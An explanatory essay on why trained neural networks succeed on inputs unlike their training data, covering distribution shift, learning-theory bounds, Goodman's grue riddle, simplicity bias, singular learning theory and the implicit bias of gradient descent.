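# Why trained AI systems succeed on inputs unlike their training data

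## What counts as unlike the training data, and why success there needs explaining

Machine learning produces a computer program from examples instead of hand-written rules. In the standard setting, supervised learning, each example pairs an input with a label, such as a photograph with the word "cat" or an email with the word "spam". A training procedure adjusts the program's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its outputs match the labels on most or all of the examples. Theorists treat the examples as random draws from a probability distribution, the training distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible pair of input and label.

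People then use the trained system on inputs that were not among the examples. Some of these come from the same distribution as the examples, such as more photographs from the same collection. Others come from a different distribution, and researchers call them out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Trained systems often get OOD inputs right, and it is not obvious why.

### Ways an input can differ

Calling something "OOD" doesn't specify how it differs from the training data. For systems that learn by acting and collecting rewards, *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the change could be in the starting conditions, the observations, the way the environment responds, or the rewards.

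In supervised learning, researchers usually split the data distribution into P(X), the distribution of inputs, and P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the input. In covariate shift, only P(X) changes. For example, a classifier trained on daytime photographs may be used at night, when the images look different but a cat should still be labeled a cat. In concept shift, the inputs stay the same but P(Y|X) changes, as when users start marking as spam a newsletter they used to welcome. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) adds label shift, where the proportions of the labels change but the examples of each label look the same as before.

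*FLUXtrapolation* (2026), a benchmark on predicting exchanges between ecosystems and the atmosphere, measures how much the inputs have changed by training a separate classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs. The more accurate the classifier is, the more the inputs have changed. For predictions about other time periods, it was mainly the relationship between inputs and outputs that had changed, so a model that fails there fails for a different reason from one that meets unfamiliar inputs.

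Checking whether the link between inputs and outputs has changed means comparing P(Y|X) at the same input in training and at test. This is impossible for an input that had no chance of appearing in training, because the training distribution does not define P(Y|X) there. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the existing definition of concept shift breaks down in this case, and replaces it with one that first matches test inputs to training inputs. So for such inputs, the training distribution alone does not determine what would count as the same rule.

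Two kinds of new input matter most for what follows. The first combines familiar parts in a new way. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that has seen yellow apples and green bananas and must now label a green apple. The second has a value outside the training range. For example, *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) trains models on small and medium-sized objects and tests them on large ones.

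Camposampiero and colleagues place test images on a scale by counting how many of the relevant attributes (shape, size, colour and so on) each must share with its closest training image. If it must share all of them, the test is in-distribution. If it need not share any, the model faces unseen values. Across more than 5,000 training runs on six image datasets, almost every model was perfect when all the attributes were shared, and none generalised properly when none had to be. In between, accuracy mostly rose with the number of shared attributes.

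The failure at the far end is less serious than it sounds, because a classifier is unlikely to produce a label that was never the right answer in training. But Schott and colleagues had their models estimate attributes as numbers, so the models could output unseen values, and they still tended to predict values within the training range. An explanation of success on unfamiliar inputs should not imply that models would succeed here too.

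### Why "outside the convex hull" is too weak a test

A geometric definition looks more exact than any of these. It would count an input as unlike the training data when the input falls outside the data's convex hull, which is the set of all weighted averages of the data points. In a plane, the hull is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Under this definition, interpolation means predicting at a point inside the hull, and extrapolation means predicting outside it.

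If every input outside the convex hull of the training data counts as unlike it, then nearly every new input counts. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) starts from a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point from the same ball almost certainly lies outside the hull of the first N points unless N exceeds roughly 2^(d/2)/d. At d = 100 that is about eleven trillion points, and a small colour photograph has thousands of dimensions, one for each colour value of each pixel.

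Even if real images occupy only a thin, structured part of that space, this doesn't reduce the number of points needed by much. Balestriero and colleagues generated data along a single curve winding through many dimensions, and the number still grew exponentially. It depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data, which can be high even for a curve.

Most test images still fell outside the hull of the training images when a network's internal representation was used instead of pixels. One experiment used a network already trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and kept just 30 of the 512 numbers in its representation of each image. About 1% of ImageNet's test images fell inside the hull, compared with none for CIFAR, a set of small photographs, and 14% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

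These were ordinary test images from the same source as the training images, and networks classify such images very well. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also observes that in high dimensions, generalising requires extrapolation even when the distribution has not changed. Whether an input lies inside the convex hull of the training data therefore does not separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, and success outside the hull does not show that extrapolating to unfamiliar inputs is easy. One has to say in what respect an input is new.

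### What classical learning theory covers

Learning theory explains success on new inputs when they come from the training distribution. A candidate function that is wrong on 5% of inputs from that distribution has a 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, chance of agreeing with 100 independently drawn examples. With enough examples, it is almost certain that every candidate with an error rate above some small ε will get at least one wrong, and so that any candidate that fits them all is nearly right on that distribution.

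How many examples are enough depends on how varied the candidates are. Theorists measure this by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the candidates can label in every possible way. Rohlfs (2022), in *Generalization in neural networks*, illustrates it with a spam filter: at a VC dimension of 50, it can reproduce any of the roughly one quadrillion ways of sorting a set of 50 emails into two bins, but for any 51 emails at least one sorting defeats it. In 1989 Blumer and three colleagues proved that, for some constant C,

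m ≥ (C · VCdim / ε) · log(1/(δε))

examples suffice. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that fits all m of them errs on at most a fraction ε of further inputs from the same distribution.

The last five words carry the whole guarantee. Examples eliminate only those candidates that err where examples fall. A function that errs solely on inputs with no chance of appearing in training survives a hundred examples, or a hundred billion. (Modern networks are also so flexible that the bound requires far more data than anyone has, even for same-distribution inputs. That is a separate puzzle.)

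The bound can be extended to some differences between the training and test distributions. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) considers the case where any event that matters at test time was at least ρ times as probable in training. The same proof then works with ερ in place of ε, so for ρ = 1/10 a learner needs somewhat more than ten times as many examples. At ρ = 0 the required number is infinite, and this is the case people usually care about, because real test distributions contain inputs that training never produced.

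*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) expresses error after deployment as error on the training distribution plus the difference between the two errors. Classical theory controls only the first term. Bounding the second requires assuming some relation between the training and deployment environments.

### One red pixel

Aaronson and colleagues have an example that makes the gap plain. Suppose someone trains a network to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, and in every training photograph the top-left pixel happens to be red. Now the network receives a photograph whose top-left pixel is yellow. Consider two functions it might have learned:

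| Animal | Top-left pixel | Occurs in training | "Cat or dog" | "Cat or dog, reversed if the pixel is not red" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Red | Yes | Cat | Cat |
| Dog | Red | Yes | Dog | Dog |
| Cat | Yellow | No | Cat | Dog |
| Dog | Yellow | No | Dog | Cat |

Both are fitting solutions, meaning they give the right answer on all the training data. More training photographs will never distinguish them, because every one has a red pixel. A network can represent the second almost as easily as the first, but the second is wrong on every photograph with a yellow pixel.

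The classical bound does not rule out a real network behaving like this, though nobody seriously expects it to, and surely they are right. This is called underspecification, where solutions that fit the training data equally well behave differently on OOD inputs. It is not limited to classifiers. *AnyGoal* (2026) notes it for networks that predict how an environment will respond to an action, where accuracy on the training combinations does not determine what the network predicts for new combinations of familiar objects and actions.

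The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the same problem in the 1940s and named it the new riddle of induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* defines a thing as "grue" if it is examined before some future time t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. (A stone does not have to change colour to be grue.) Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but they imply different colours for the next emerald first examined after t. Being examined before t is like the red pixel in that it holds throughout the evidence and then stops holding.

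Goodman argued that whether "grue" seems contrived and "green" simple depends on the language one starts from. The mirror image of "grue" is "bleen", which means blue if examined before t and otherwise green. To a speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words, "green" is the contrived one, because it means "grue if examined before t and otherwise bleen".

The same move works for the classifier. Let x be the animal (0 for cat, 1 for dog) and y the pixel's color (0 for red, 1 for yellow). The reversed rule is x ⊕ y, which equals 1 when exactly one of the two is 1. If we take z = x ⊕ y as a basic feature in place of x, the reversed rule is just z, and "cat or dog" becomes z ⊕ y. So anyone who appeals to simplicity needs to say which vocabulary they are measuring it in.

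Goodman's own solution was entrenchment. People have used "green" in many past predictions and "grue" in none, so we prefer "green". This seems a fair description of human practice, but a network that starts from random parameters has no history of predictions, so something other than entrenchment must explain why it favors one generalization over another.

### The count of possible functions

The red pixel leaves two candidates. No Free Lunch theorems use counting to show how bad the problem is in general. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a version small enough to check by hand. Suppose an unknown function maps each of 19 inputs, numbered 0 to 18, to any of 19 outputs, numbered the same way. A learner sees that 4 maps to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and has to predict the output for 0.

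Sixteen inputs remain unobserved, and each could have any of 19 outputs, so 19¹⁶ functions (about 288 quintillion) fit the data. Exactly 19¹⁵ of these send 0 to 0, another 19¹⁵ send 0 to 1, and so on for every output. The functions split evenly in the same way on every other unseen input. A learner that weights them all equally therefore gives each possible output for an unseen input a probability of 1/19, the same as before it saw any data.

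Most people would guess f(x) = x and answer 0, but x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, taking remainders on division by 19, also fits the three observations and gives 9. Learning theory recommends choosing from a small set of candidates, but that doesn't favour either function over the other. There are only 361 straight lines a₁x + a₀ in this arithmetic, against 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less, but there are also only 361 functions of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, including the cubic above.

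Ebtekar and colleagues argue that experience with earlier problems cannot alone show which sets to prefer, because learning which kinds of function tend to occur is another learning problem, and the same count applies to it. They illustrate this with a toy version of evolution. In a vast population of creatures, each is born with a fixed function and survives a day only if it answers that day's input correctly. If the first three inputs are 4, 8 and 11, every creature still alive after three days is right on all three. But if the original population contained all functions in equal numbers, the survivors do no better than chance on a new input on the fourth day.

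The count shows that training examples cannot fully explain success. Any learner that beats chance on unseen inputs prefers some solutions that fit the training examples over others, and that preference does not come from the examples. The count does not imply that learning will fail, because it treats every function as an equally likely target, and the problems people care about are surely nothing like that.

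### Inductive bias, shortcuts and reliability

Such a preference is called an inductive bias. Rohlfs, following Mitchell's 1997 definition, describes it as the modelling assumptions needed for inference beyond the sample. For neural networks, it is safer to define the term broadly as whatever makes a learning method favour some solutions that fit the data over others, whether or not anybody thought of it as an assumption. How much a bias helps depends on how well it matches the problem. A learner that prefers straight lines does well if the truth is f(x) = x and badly if it is the cubic.

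Biases can also favour the wrong feature. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in training but not in the cases where people later use the system. If every heart in the training images is small and every square is large, a network can name the shape from its size. Schott and colleagues built tests like this, holding large hearts and small squares out of training. The red pixel is not a shortcut, because it never varies in training and so predicts nothing there. Using size helps a network during training and using the pixel does not, which may be part of why people commonly worry about shortcuts but not about reversed cats.

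A single right answer is weak evidence that the preference was a good one. Someone who labels photographs of cats and dogs by tossing a coin will get about half of them right, but will get ten in a row right only about once in a thousand tries. Reliability means being right consistently over a range of inputs, so a claim of reliability must state the range. The image models that were perfect on familiar combinations of attributes but failed on unseen values were reliable only over the first range.

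Calling an output "right" also presupposes a standard. "Dog" is the wrong answer for a cat with a yellow pixel in the corner because the people who built or use the classifier want it to name the animal, not because of anything in the training photographs. The input-output behaviour they want is the intended function, and they judge success against it. Designers' intentions therefore help explain why "cat" is correct, but it is disputed whether they also help explain why the network outputs "cat".

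The rival explanations differ mainly over where the helpful preference comes from. One is that most of the parameter settings that fit the data compute simple functions, so a learner that lands on any of them will probably land on a simple one. Another is that the preference comes from the path training takes to a solution. A third is that it comes from the architecture, the network's fixed structure, which may happen to match the structure of the task. Other explanations put less weight on the learner. Training data may be so broad that inputs which look new contain little that is new, in which case the example with the constant pixel is unrepresentative. The world may have regularities that make some preferences helpful nearly everywhere, for instance if most labels depend on only a few features, an idea that Aaronson and colleagues turn into a theorem. And designers choose the data, the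 architecture and the training procedure, and keep only the systems that do what they wanted.

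## Simplicity as the explanation: most parameter settings compute simple functions

Without any training, and with every parameter set at random, most neural networks that people use give answers that follow a simple pattern across inputs. On one view, this explains most of the success of trained networks too. If random settings usually compute simple functions, then so do random settings that fit the training data, and a simple function that fits the data will probably be right on new inputs if the true rule is also simple.

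### From parameters to functions

*Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) describes this using the parameter-function map, which takes each setting θ of a network's parameters to the function f_θ that the network computes. Many settings lead to the same function. If θ is chosen at random, the probability P(f) of getting a function f is the share of parameter space that leads to it. Training searches among parameters, so a function with a large share should be easier to find.

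Some functions take up a much larger share of the possible parameter settings than others, because a simple function leaves most parameters free. If the weights leading into the output are all zero, the network gives every input the same answer, whatever its other parameters are. An irregular function needs many parameters to take particular values. Similarly, if one types random bits into a computer, a given 20-bit program turns up about once in a million attempts, whatever bits follow it, and a given 40-bit program about once in a trillion.

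The length of the shortest program that produces an object is its Kolmogorov complexity, the standard measure of descriptive complexity. No algorithm can compute it for every object, so researchers use an approximation K̃, often based on how well a string compresses under the Lempel-Ziv method (the one behind zip files). Valle Pérez and colleagues apply a bound from earlier work on maps in general:

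P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b)

Here a and b depend on the map but not on f. With a = 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the upper bound on P(f). The bound covers maps that are easy to describe and that send many inputs to the same output, and networks appear to meet both conditions. It limits how common complex functions can be but does not guarantee that simple ones are common, so it does not prove that networks are biased toward simple functions.

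To test whether most parameter settings compute simple functions, Valle Pérez and colleagues randomly sampled the parameters of a small network with seven binary inputs and one binary output. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs, so each function can be written as a string of 128 outputs. "Always answer 0" is 128 zeros, and "copy the first input" is 64 zeros followed by 64 ones. Most of the 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible strings have no pattern. If random parameters produced every function equally often, the same function would almost never appear twice.

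In samples of up to ten billion random parameter settings, some functions appeared many times, and all the common ones had low complexity. The frequencies closely matched a formula with no adjustable constants, in which the r-th most common function has probability 1/(r · ln 2¹²⁸). The formula gives the most common function a probability of about 1 in 89. Results were similar for other measures of complexity, such as the size of the smallest logical expression for the function, and for a larger network labelling 1,000 photographs from CIFAR-10.

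### Weakening the bias

Networks have this bias and also succeed, but that does not show that the bias causes the success. Earlier studies could not change the bias much, so some other property of networks might have been responsible. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, found a way to weaken the bias. They used networks whose units apply tanh, an S-shaped function, and drew the initial weights from a bell curve with standard deviation σ_w. When σ_w is small, the network is in an ordered regime, where similar inputs get similar outputs. When σ_w is large, the network is in a chaotic regime, where each layer amplifies small differences, and the bias towards simple functions is weaker.

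They returned to functions of seven binary inputs, trained networks to zero error on 64 of the 128 possible inputs, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and picking one at random did no better than chance, as the No Free Lunch count implies. Networks with σ_w = 1 did well when the target function was simple, and networks with σ_w = 8 did significantly worse. For very complex targets, all of them did badly.

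The surprising part is that the σ_w = 8 network still has a strong preference for simplicity. By Mingard and colleagues' estimate, it gives the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times the probability of an average one. That isn't enough, because complex functions are so numerous. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), their combined probability is proportional to

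2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K)

At α = 1 the two factors cancel, and every level of complexity is about equally likely. At α = 0.9, functions with K = 100 are together 32 times as likely as functions with K = 50, and the total probability keeps growing with K. The σ_w = 1 network was close to α = 1, so "most parameter settings compute simple functions" is a little loose, at least for this network. It gives the few simple functions about as much total probability as the enormous number of complex ones.

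Training then selects functions that fit the data. Mingard and colleagues multiplied the probability of each level of complexity before training by (1 − ε)^m, the chance that a function with error rate ε fits all m random examples. The result closely predicted the complexity of the functions that trained networks learned. With more examples, the complexity of the learned functions clustered around that of the target function.

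The explanation needs structured data, because a preference for simple functions is useless if no simple function fits the true labels. On 1,000 MNIST digits and 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, error rose as σ_w and the number of layers increased. When Mingard and colleagues replaced 25% or 50% of the digit labels with wrong ones, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the more strongly biased network shrank. They claim to explain only why networks with so many parameters generalise at all. They think much of the recent progress in systems such as GPT-4 probably comes from other biases, which the training procedure introduces.

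### Why spare parameters help

Classical theory treats extra parameters as a danger. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, prove that they can be nearly harmless. Their learner guesses and checks: it draws random networks until one fits all the training data, and keeps that one. They assume that some narrow network, the "teacher", gives the correct labels, and let p̃ be the probability that a random wide network computes the same function as the teacher. Then

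m ≥ (−log p̃ + 3 log(2/δ)) / ε

examples are enough for the learner's error to be below ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

The learner needs at most about 1/p̃ draws to find a copy of the teacher, so it is in effect choosing from a list of about 1/p̃ functions fixed in advance. According to classical theory, the number of examples needed is then proportional to the logarithm of the list's length.

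The argument also requires that p̃ not be too small. A wide network can copy a narrow one by matching the narrow network's units and switching off the rest of its own. Once a unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can be anything, so many parameter settings produce the same copy. For example, a network with 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden units, one output and a scaling factor on each unit, which makes units easier to switch off, has 103,002 parameters. If a teacher with ten hidden units exists, the bound on −log p̃ is what one would expect from a network with only 3,012 parameters.

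The bound is hard to apply to real photographs because nobody knows how narrow a teacher network could be and still label them correctly. Buzaglo and colleagues calculate that their bound would match the actual error of ResNet50, a standard image network, on ImageNet only if there were a teacher with about 159,000 parameters, and they can't check whether one exists.

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, treats spare parameters more generally. It studies models in which many parameter settings compute the same function, such as neural networks. Consider two parameters, w₁ and w₂, and a loss (the measure of error that training reduces) equal to w₁² + w₂². The settings with loss below ε fill a disc of area πε, so halving ε halves the area. Now suppose w₂ has no effect, so the loss is just w₁². The settings with loss below ε then fill a strip of width 2√ε,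 and halving ε shrinks the strip only by a factor of √2. The second solution is degenerate, meaning that the parameters can move in some direction without raising the loss.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) gives the general rule that, near a solution, the volume of settings with loss within ε of the minimum scales as ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient. It is 1 for the disc and 1/2 for the strip. λ is half the number of parameters when there is no degeneracy, and degeneracy can make it far lower.

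In this theory, solutions with lower λ are simpler, and Bayesian learning, which weights every parameter setting by how well it predicts the data, favours them. According to *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026), if solutions A and B have equal loss, the odds in favour of A after n examples are roughly n^(λ_B − λ_A). If A's λ is lower by 1, the odds are about a million to one after a million examples. Solutions with lower λ also predict better, because the expected error on new data from the same distribution is about λ/n (*Math for AI safety*, 2026). These results hold for Bayesian learners, but it is still a hypothesis that gradient descent, the usual training method, ends up with the same solutions.

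A solution that occupies more volume needs less precision to specify, so it has a shorter description. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem about codes that makes this precise. They also compressed Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and found that models with a higher estimated λ tended to compress less well.

### The bias depends on the parts

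Neural networks' bias toward simple functions depends on their design, as Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) show in *Neural Redshift*. They sampled random, untrained networks of many designs and measured how complex their functions were, for instance by how rapidly the output fluctuates as the input changes. The activation function, which each unit applies to its total input, made a large difference. With ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, virtually every random network computed a simple function, regardless of its depth or the size of its weights. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activations, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size.

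Other common components also affect how simple a network's functions tend to be. Residual connections, which let a signal skip past a layer, push towards simplicity, as does layer normalisation, which rescales the signal inside the network. Multiplying internal signals together, as the attention layers of language models do, pushes towards complexity. Width has no effect. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no bias towards slow or rapid fluctuations. With random parameters, its functions looked like white noise, and it was practically useless after training.

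Teney and colleagues then gave networks a task on which a bias toward simple functions hurts. The network receives a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15 and must decide whether the remainder, when their sum is divided by M, is at most M/2. For smaller M, the right answer flips more often as the sum grows. ReLU networks solved the version with M = 10. With M = 7 and M = 4, they could reach perfect accuracy on the training data but failed on new inputs. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three versions after the researchers tuned the complexity of the functions these networks were biased toward.

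So a network's bias helps when it matches the network's tasks. Matching their complexity was not enough, because some activation functions failed however carefully Teney and colleagues tuned them.

### Solomonoff induction from a vantage point

Ebtekar and colleagues, whose count of possible functions showed that some preference must come before the data, use a version of Solomonoff induction to explain why that preference should be for simple functions. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, treats every possible computer program as a candidate predictor. Each program starts with a weight of about 2^(−length), so shorter programs start with more, and weight then shifts towards the programs that predict well.

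Let ν(x) be the probability that a predictor ν gave to the data x that occurred, and let its loss be L(ν, x) = log(1/ν(x)). If ν has weight w in the mixture, the mixture gives x a probability of at least w · ν(x), so the mixture's loss exceeds ν's by at most log(1/w). This bound is roughly the length of ν's program in bits. A 1,000-bit program can therefore beat the mixture by at most about 1,000 bits in total, however long the data go on.

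That guarantee is weak against specialised predictors with a lot of background knowledge, since their programs are long. Ebtekar and colleagues deal with this by giving Solomonoff induction access to everything already known. An information vantage point is a computer together with a store of data q, such as a snapshot of the World Wide Web. What counts is then the shortest command that reaches something. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but a command that downloads it is short. They write M^q for Solomonoff induction with access to q, and μ_p for a rival predictor whose code is p. Their theorem is

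L(M^q, x) − L(μ_p, x) ≤ MI^q(p : x) + constant

The term MI^q(p : x) is the number of bits that p saves in describing x for someone who already has q. The constant depends only on the choice of computer. A rival predictor p can therefore do much better than q only if its code contains information about the data that q lacks. The paper also proves that no short program can create such information, so someone could write the better predictor only by luck or after seeing some of the answers.

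In the earlier example, the three observations 4, 8 and 11 each map to themselves. A short program can pick out f(x) = x from the first observation alone. A program needs all three observations to pick out the rival cubic, unless equivalent information is written into it.

No computer can run Solomonoff induction, so the theorem describes an ideal. Ebtekar and colleagues see signs that real systems come close to it. One sign is the result of Buzaglo and colleagues, because a small network can encode a small logical circuit. But a narrow network is not the same as a short program. Ebtekar and colleagues say it is not yet known whether the bias in parameter space extends to all short programs, or what that would mean for practical training methods.

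### Simple in which language?

Goodman's "grue" example showed that what looks simple depends on one's vocabulary. The problem is worse than that example suggests, because we can turn any preference among functions into a preference for simplicity by choosing a code that gives the preferred functions short descriptions. Ebtekar and colleagues admit that simplicity then looks like a name for any preference we happen to have.

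Ebtekar and colleagues respond by giving up on absolute simplicity and measuring it relative to a vantage point, q, which contains the information already available. If someone has a useful language, it is in q, and a short command can retrieve it. This works well for a researcher with an internet connection. An untrained network has no such store of information, and Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that its vantage point might contain only common computing primitives.

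For networks, a more direct reply is that the parameter-function map fixes the language, so nobody has to choose it. Urdshals and colleagues construct a code that gives shorter descriptions to functions that fill more of parameter space, and one can estimate that volume without deciding in advance what ought to look simple. The claim is also refutable, since random networks could have been biased towards functions that look complex by every ordinary measure, and with some activation functions they are. The explanation therefore does not seem empty. But this does not show why the language built into ReLU networks should suit photographs or English. To explain that, one has to look at the world and at the people who chose ReLU.

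### Most of the evidence is in-distribution

Strictly speaking, most of this work explains success on familiar kinds of input. Mingard and colleagues tested on inputs from the same source as the training inputs. In the seven-input experiment, no test input appeared in training, but the inputs were divided into training and test sets at random. The theorem of Buzaglo and colleagues and the λ/n formula also concern error on the training distribution.

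Proponents can answer that a preference among whole functions also covers their outputs on inputs unlike the training data. For example, a classifier might tell cats from dogs but reverse its answers when one particular pixel is not red. If photographs have 4,096 pixels, describing this rule takes 12 more bits than describing the ordinary "cat or dog" rule, because it must also specify the pixel. With P(f) proportional to 2^(−K), the ordinary rule is about 4,000 times as likely. This calculation favors the right rule for a plausible reason, but it relies on a formula that researchers have tested on much smaller problems.

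Wang and Murfet came closer to testing this directly. They trained transformers, the architecture behind language models, to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. One requires the brackets to nest properly, and the other requires only equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The string ")(" satisfies only the second. Wang and Murfet worked out which training examples would raise λ for one rule relative to the other, gave those examples more weight, and retrained. The share of networks that learned each rule shifted as predicted. So complexity, as measured by λ, does seem to affect which rule a network learns, and hence how it classifies strings unlike those in training. However, this is a toy task, and the networks did not all learn the same rule.

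The theorem of Ebtekar and colleagues does not assume that past and future data share a distribution, but it limits only how much a learner's total loss over a whole sequence can exceed that of other predictors. All of that extra loss could fall on the first few unfamiliar inputs, so the theorem does not guarantee that the learner will succeed on them.

### When the simplest function is a shortcut

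A preference for simplicity can also lead a network to learn the wrong function. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built images by placing an MNIST digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class always paired a zero with a car, and the other a one with a truck. Either half identifies the class, but telling a zero from a one is much simpler than telling a car from a truck.

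The trained networks used only the digit. When Shah and colleagues shuffled the digits among the test images, a standard score for separating the two classes fell to 0.5, the value expected from guessing. When they shuffled the photographs instead, the score stayed at 1.0, so the networks would have failed as vehicle classifiers. On artificial data, networks relied on the simplest feature even when it was less accurate than the complex ones, which lowered their accuracy even on the training distribution. Neither averaging several networks nor training on deliberately altered inputs helped.

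In a way this is good evidence for the simplicity view, because it correctly predicts what the networks do on inputs where the two halves disagree. But the view cannot predict whether that behavior is what people intended. Simplicity leads to success on unfamiliar inputs only if the intended function is also the simplest one that fits the training data, and for these images it may not be.

Teney and colleagues offer a partial remedy. They placed a band of colour beside each handwritten digit and made the label depend on both, so that a network could predict well from either. Networks strongly biased towards simple functions relied on the colour. As they shifted the bias towards more complex functions, accuracy on the digit rose to a peak and then fell. Networks can therefore avoid this shortcut, but finding the peak required test images in which the colour no longer predicted the label, and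 someone had to decide that the networks should use the digit rather than the colour.

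## Training as the explanation: how gradient descent chooses among solutions

Gradient descent starts from one setting of the parameters and repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, so the solution it reaches depends on the starting point and on the steps determined by the training examples. The implicit bias of training is the part of a learner's inductive bias that comes from this procedure and not from the architecture. If a learner instead drew random parameters until some setting fitted the data, its inductive bias would come entirely from the parameter-function map. For the simplest models, one can derive the implicit bias of training by hand.

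### The smallest weights that fit

A linear model multiplies each feature of the input x by a weight and adds up the results, which gives w·x. When features outnumber examples, infinitely many weight settings usually fit the data exactly. With squared error as the loss, each step of gradient descent is

w ← w − η Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

where η is the step size and the sum runs over the training examples. The step only ever adds multiples of the training inputs to w. So if training starts from w = 0, w is always a weighted sum of training inputs.

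Call the fitting solution that training reaches w*, and write any other as w* + d. Both give the right output on every training input, so d·xᵢ = 0 for all i. Because w* is a weighted sum of those inputs, d·w* = 0 too, and Pythagoras's theorem gives

‖w* + d‖² = ‖w*‖² + ‖d‖²

Every other solution that fits the training data therefore has a larger norm than w*. Gradient descent starting from zero finds this smallest-norm solution even though the loss does not penalize large weights.

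How this affects performance on inputs unlike the training data depends on the features. For example, a model might classify photographs of dogs and cats using two features, a and b. Feature a is +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and the correct output is a. Feature b is some other property of the photograph. The model outputs ua + vb, where the weights u and v both start at zero. Half the training photographs show dogs.

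| b in training | Final weights (u, v) | b at test | Output at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | a |
| Always 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | a |
| Always equal to a | (½, ½) | −a | 0 |

When b is always 0, every update to v is zero, so v keeps its initial value. A model that started from zero ignores b when b later becomes 1. But if v had started at 3, the model would call every such photograph a dog, and no amount of training on the same data would have corrected it. (Weight decay, a common addition that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, would.)

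When b is always 1, v is a constant added to every output. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, the average loss is proportional to (u − 1)² + v², so training brings v to 0 from any starting value. With more dogs than cats, v rises for a while, because favouring "dog" lowers the loss, and then returns to 0 as u approaches 1. The implicit bias isn't needed to explain this result, since (1, 0) is the only exact fit to the data. The trained model then gives the right answer whatever the value of b.

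When b always equals a, the weights on a and b receive identical updates, so they stay equal and stop at ½ each. The weights (1, 0) also fit, but their squared norm is 1, compared with ½ for the equal weights. If b drops to 0 at test time, the output is a/2, which still has the right sign. If b changes to −a, the two terms cancel and the output is 0. With three copies of b, each of the four weights is ¼, and reversing the sign of the copies gives −a/2, which always has the wrong sign. In the same way, a shortcut spread over many pixels, such as a background, could outweigh the animal in an image.

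The classifier that reverses its answers when the corner pixel is not red is also a case of duplication. Let p be +1 for a red pixel and −1 for any other colour. A linear model of a and p cannot represent the reversal, but a network can compute the product ap. In training p is always 1, so ap is a copy of a. If both features have equal strength, they share the weight equally, and the output for a cat with a yellow pixel is 0. The network gives the right answer only if it represents ap more weakly than a. If ap has a tenth of the strength of a, the smallest-norm weights are about 0.99 for a and 0.099 for ap, and the output is 0.98a. Gradient descent therefore favours the features that the network represents strongly, but this does not explain why those features are the useful ones.

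### Classification and the order of learning

Classifiers usually train on a different loss, such as log(1 + e^(−y w·x)) with labels y = ±1. This loss never reaches zero. Once the model classifies every example correctly, larger weights lower the loss further, so the weights grow without limit. Only their direction affects the predicted labels. The examples nearest the boundary have the largest remaining loss and eventually account for most of each update.

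Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that the direction of w converges to the maximum-margin solution, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. This is also the direction of the smallest w that satisfies y w·x ≥ 1 on every example, so the result is closely related to the smallest-norm result. Each copy of a duplicated feature still gets half the weight. A feature that is always 0 still keeps its initial weight, but that weight matters less as the others grow. Because they grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, the initial weight can take a very long time to become negligible.

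Gradient descent also learns some things before others. In linear regression, each step multiplies the error along a direction in which the inputs have variance λ by (1 − ηλ), where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.5, ten steps remove 99.9% of the error where λ = 1 and only 5% where λ = 0.01. Neural networks show a similar pattern, called spectral bias. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Rahaman et al., 2019) reports that ReLU networks trained to fit sums of sine waves learned the low-frequency waves before the high-frequency ones, even when the high-frequency waves had larger amplitudes.

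A function made of slow waves changes little between nearby inputs, so spectral bias helps with unfamiliar inputs that are close to familiar ones. It helps much less with inputs far from the data. Learning easy features first can also do harm. In the images that paired a digit with a vehicle, learning the easier digit brought the loss close to zero. This left little gradient for learning the vehicles, which may be part of why the networks ignored them.

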